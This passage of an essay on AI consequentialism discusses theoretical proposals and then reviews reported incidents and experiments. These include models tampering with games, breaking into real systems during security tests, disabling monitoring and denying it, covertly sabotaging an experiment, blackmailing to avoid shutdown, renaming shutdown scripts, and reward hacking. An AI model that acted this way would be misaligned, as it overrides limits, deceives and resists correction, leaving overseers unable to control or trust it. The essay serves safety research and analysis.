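If the trouble comes from choosing actions by their predicted results, designers could try to build an AI that doesn't choose that way. Proposals include an oracle, which only answers questions, and an imitator, which does what a particular human would do. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. *Implicit consequentialism* presents the best case for designs like his by imagining a machine that always carries out the instruction its user would give. The machine plans ahead when the user does, but it has no goal of its own that anyone could specify wrongly. The essay also warns that such a system may still be optimizing internally.

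On Arbital, Yudkowsky first argues that such proposals may give up usefulness to gain safety. Many people who propose oracles want to ask them for plans that humans would carry out. To produce a good plan, the oracle must connect actions with their results. One could build an oracle that doesn't model the effects of its own answers, so that it could not set out to manipulate its readers. But if its plan has a harmful side effect that nobody foresaw, people will still cause that harm by carrying out the plan.

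A system that accurately imitates a person who plans must also represent planning somewhere inside it. Supporters of imitation answer that no human has ever taken control of all humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. This is a good reply for close imitations, but they can do only about what a person can, so developers who want more capable systems will have to add something else.

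His second argument is that strong optimization tends to produce consequentialists. Natural selection cannot forecast, but it selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who can. Similarly, if a search is strong enough and covers a general enough range of designs, some of the best designs might be ones that plan. A capable machine may also need to choose what to think about by predicting where each line of thought will lead.

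Yudkowsky concludes that the research will take more than leaving out one part of the AI, not that it is hopeless. Some instrumental convergence might remain even in an AI that makes no forecasts. For example, if an AI does better after its programmers give it more computing power, reinforcement could make it repeat whatever it did that led them to provide it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this in the comments on Arbital's page about the nearest unblocked strategy. Christiano saw that problem as one of many reasons not to build an AI that maximizes an explicitly defined goal. He suggested that researchers who deny it is a problem may mean that sophisticated AI systems won't be designed that way.

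Yudkowsky had trouble finding a point on which he and Christiano sharply disagreed. He proposed asking whether the advanced agents that matter will either be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and his own answer was yes. He supposed that Christiano would say no and give approval-directed agents as the exception. He bet that these agents would also turn out to take such a maximum once someone worked out the design in detail.

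Yudkowsky seems right about the maximum, at least for an agent that searches widely for the action with the highest predicted approval. Such an agent might find actions that the overseer wrongly approves, just as it might find plans that a language model wrongly approves. But because the agent maximizes approval, it has no reason to disable the off-switch if the overseer would give that a low rating, however much it could achieve by staying on. Christiano's design therefore seems to answer the argument from convergence better than the argument from unforeseen maxima.

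### Preferences about the whole course of events

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes would give an AI other kinds of preferences alongside consequentialist ones. He expects a future type of AI, built on learning methods like the brain's, to be ruthless by default, but he thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action has finished, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, but sees no reason why it must have only those.

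In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. If the AI instead wants the person to *keep* power throughout, it presumably has to let them go on correcting it. He calls this a toy example, not a plan for building an AI.

He considers three reasons for expecting purely consequentialist AIs:

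- They might outcompete the others. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence could stop rivals from appearing without being a pure consequentialist itself.
- An AI's preferences about the future might crowd out its other preferences as it reflects on them. Byrnes doubts this, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one instead of looking for loopholes.
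- Training might favour AIs that pursue reward by any means. Byrnes finds this worry "real and scary" for the usual kinds of reward, and hopes that studying how the brain produces compassion will suggest better ones.

A commenter objected that an AI's preferences about its own conduct may not survive when it builds a successor. An AI that merely objects to committing murder needn't give its successor the same objection, whereas one that wants more people alive will want its successor to want that too. The commenter compared the first AI to someone who is disgusted by insects but happy to let another person pick them up. Byrnes answered with the example about keeping power. That preference is about how the world should go, whoever is acting, so the AI would want its successor to share it. Commenters also denied that Yudkowsky expects AIs to care only about the distant future, and Byrnes added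 a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Byrnes's AI is still a consequentialist in the broader sense that it chooses by predicted results. To keep somebody in power, it must predict what would take power away from them. Byrnes is changing which outcomes the AI favours, and therefore which intermediate steps help.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky had argued earlier about how widely this broader sense applies. Ngo said that even powerful abstractions, including consequentialism, get messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky objected that this tells us little unless we can say in which direction the mess changes the result. Ngo answered that it predictably makes the abstraction less applicable, and Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply, with some mess around them. Ngo later gave the example of people's instinct not to kill, which they often don't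 experience as a way of reaching any goal. Yudkowsky answered that people are bad at noticing their own consequentialist structure. If so, a flat refusal to kill is no evidence against the theory, which makes the theory hard to test. A more informative test would be whether the refusal persists when the person knows that killing would lead to the outcome they prefer.

### The dispute over Amodei's essay

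In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disputes the pessimistic argument that an AI trained on many tasks where power helps will learn to seek power in general. He objects that this is a vague argument about incentives rather than a proof, and that it assumes AI models pursue a single narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner". Anthropic's researchers instead find that models have many humanlike motivations, or "personas", which they pick up from the human writing used to train them. Later training mainly selects among these personas, but it can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so that the model need not work out every method from the goal alone.

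Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. A contributor to the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* disagreed and quoted Amodei's passage about hidden assumptions. The charge seems half right. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a single narrow goal or a perfectly consistent agent, so finding many motives in a model doesn't refute it. But teaching a model how to work is relevant to the argument, because a model that follows a learned method may never search for a plan that involves gaining power.

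Critics answered that a capable AI will notice that power helps with nearly everything. Amodei's defenders replied that an AI could notice this and still not act on it, unless training had made it care about power. The critics responded that consequentialist reasoning is powerful in general, however a particular AI is designed. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a given AI will use such reasoning to gain power.

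The critics' case is stronger if training pushes AI systems toward consequentialism, as Byrnes thinks it does. In 2025 he estimated that language models got about 99% of their competence from imitating human text, which is also why they usually behaved decently. Training on tasks with checkable answers instead selects for success by any means. If AI systems get more of their ability from that training, the personas they learned from human writing may restrain them less.

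Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours will be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might seek power because it has taken on a power-hungry character from fiction. Removing consequentialist reasoning would not prevent this, because the model need not predict that power would help it achieve anything.

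## What AI systems have done so far

The behaviour of actual AI systems can test three parts of the argument: whether they leave the domain their designers had in mind, whether they do so by forecasting consequences, and whether a prohibition stops them. The first well-known case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976. It consisted of rules of thumb, including some for changing its own rules. Lenat was frustrated that an earlier program of his had been confined to a single domain, so he applied Eurisko to several, including chip design.

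### Winning games by other means

In 1981 Lenat entered a fleet designed by Eurisko in the US championship of a science-fiction wargame, in which players build fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. The fleet won with 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. The organizers changed the rules extensively. In 1982 Eurisko found that the rules let it destroy its own ships, so it could keep much the same strategy, and it won again. The organizers said they would abolish the competition if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it.

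A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offered Eurisko's wins as a real example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The example fits well, since the rule change was a patch and the next winning plan was close to the one the patch was meant to exclude. But Eurisko searched only within the game. It designed fleets under the published rules, and any forecasts it made were about battles, not referees or opponents. So patches can fail even against a search within a single domain. A threat to end the tournament finally worked, by influencing Lenat rather than his program.

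In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some of them sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. This is real-world chess, where a player can act on the computer running the game as well as move the pieces.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found the same thing in a simpler board game. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board to give itself two in a row, then completing the line. Another response changed the code so that a full board counted as a win. These models described the result they expected before acting, so they were fairly clearly forecasting. However, the quoted o3-mini responses are labelled "creative" and "evil", and the prompts may have invited such moves.

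### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems while looking for a secret hidden in a simulated network. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's first explanation was that they believed they were still in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating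 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in some of which Claude worked around a restriction. Anthropic called their impact minimal. Later that month OpenAI reported that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as suggesting that this was "benign" over-persistence and admitting that it has no "satisfying explanation".

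In one of the July cases, Mythos 5 pursued a plan that crossed several domains. It tried to get a fictional company's computers to install malicious software, which it first had to publish on a real public website. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and went back a step to look for a different email provider. This is backward chaining, much like the chess player's plan for buying milk. The attempt to get money is also a small example of gathering resources for a goal unrelated to money.

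Mythos 5 also foresaw the harm. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the software, which fifteen real systems ran.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation after restarting the model from various points in the run with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reasoning biased towards carrying on and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

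Like the test for pseudoconsequentialism, the experiment changed what the model knew about the results of its actions. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was overwhelming. It may have planned carefully towards the secret and given almost no weight to anyone else, as Arbital's account would predict for a goal that leaves out something people value. Or it may have had a trained habit of persisting that its forecasts of harm didn't affect, which could produce the same behaviour.

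Among the other models in the July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model was much less likely to go ahead when given added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realized where it was, but carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic found no sign in any of these cases that a model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

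The July cases are poor evidence about prohibitions because the prompts contained none. They falsely said there was no internet access, and Anthropic later advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The October cases are a better test, and some restrictions failed in them. Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, and found ways around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

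The clearest case of a model forecasting how people would react comes from a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which put models in charge of experiments at a fictional AI project. In the story, the AI had objected that the next experiment would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. The project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and restart it. It concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," and replaced a file so that the experiment would appear to succeed while changing nothing.

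Here Gemini moved from programming into office politics, predicted what its colleagues would do, and chose a route the restriction did not cover. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. The other eleven models hid an intervention only once in 220 runs, although many intervened openly. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. Its aim was to protect another model's ability to object, not to gain anything for itself, so the case supports the argument about unblocked strategies more than the argument about instrumental convergence.

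### Shutdown

Yudkowsky expects a system that can plan across domains and knows that people can switch it off to resist shutdown. A critic argued in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already met Arbital's threshold for strategic awareness but did not resist as predicted. This is evidence against the view that awareness alone is enough to cause resistance. Arbital also requires the system to use that knowledge when choosing actions, and an ordinary conversation gives a model little reason to think about its off-switch. Experimenters have therefore built situations in which a shutdown would interfere with something the model is trying to do.

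*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the best-known results. In one experiment, Anthropic gave fictional emails to Claude 4, which could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is a cross-domain plan in Yudkowsky's sense because it connects a fact about computing with a fact about someone's private life. Gulf News reports that Anthropic has since traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). If that is right, Claude may have been acting out a familiar character, as Amodei suggests models do, and the convergence argument explains less of what happened.

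Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned the models that using the command again would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

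Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. In the final version, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
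|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message came | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Many of the model's actions in the other 93% of runs were harmless, such as submitting its answers early or saving its work. But even when instructed to comply, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning included finishing the task or keeping its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions, and that this setup provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

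Palisade replied that it had never claimed there was such a drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But some models still resisted when it tried DeepMind's wording about priority. It added that it had found the resistance in roughly the second setup it tried, whereas someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour.

Both sides therefore think the models resisted shutdown because of their task, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. A commenter on the DeepMind post likewise argued that the models avoided shutdown because it would stop them from doing something else. The commenter thought the clearer instruction fixed only one such behaviour and would not stop a model from, for example, reporting its user to the government. Someone replied that this narrow reasoning about a particular task explained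 all the results and was different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, because a system that applied the narrow reasoning to more tasks would end up with the general tendency. A post on the blog thezvi similarly describes OpenAI's models as using "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete tasks despite their restrictions.

The last two rows of the table help to separate these views. An agent that cares only about the maths problems loses nothing by shutting down once it has finished them, so complying then is not evidence against the convergence argument. But an agent with lasting goals of its own would have a reason to avoid replacement, and Gemini never tried to. Either it had no such goals in this setting or it gave more weight to the instruction. One clear sentence was enough in every run, whereas in Arbital's story about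 the shutdown button, each patch leads to a new way around it.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. But he denies that the experiments show these systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe, because none of the tasks involved serious harm and most of the resistance that continued despite instructions to allow shutdown came from Grok 4.

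### Steady aims or a hot mess

Many AI failures have no recognizable aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from inconsistency. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

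Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

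This is evidence against picturing AI systems as tidy maximizers, but error-incoherence is only a share. A better model can have less bias and less variance than a worse one and still score higher on it. It also compares runs with each other, so it can't show whether any single run was well planned. Suppose a model should never do some harmful thing but does it in a fraction $p$ of its runs. If harm counts as 1 and restraint as 0, the squared error is $p$ and the squared bias is $p^2$, so variance's share is

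$$\frac{p - p^2}{p} = 1 - p$$

Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43 in the UK institute's tests. If all 43 were attempts at one task, its failures would look mostly incoherent, with an incoherence share of 79%, compared with 5% for Gemini, which intervened in 19 of 20 runs. But a bad run by Mythos 5 could still involve a long and competent plan, and the 34 runs that went well would not help the people it affected.

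### What training rewards

Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to its July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could cheat on. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This supports Byrnes's worry that rewarding success can teach a model to pursue it by any means.

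In an earlier training run, Anthropic added a reward meant to encourage honesty, but the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers, so the reward was something like a failed patch. The same model wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

Training can also reduce harmful behaviour. Lynch and colleagues credit Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, partly through *Teaching Claude why*, which trains a model on the reasons for good conduct. This resembles Armstrong's hope that an AI could learn the rule behind its patches. Gulf News reports that, according to Anthropic, its newer models no longer blackmail at all. But that result comes from known tests, and Lynch and colleagues found four other kinds of failure across the industry's 2026 models.

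Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning in the July incidents to a single cause. The bias did not become more common during the training runs the company examined, so the training tasks probably did not reward it directly. More alignment training reduced it on a separate test, and the newest models showed it least.
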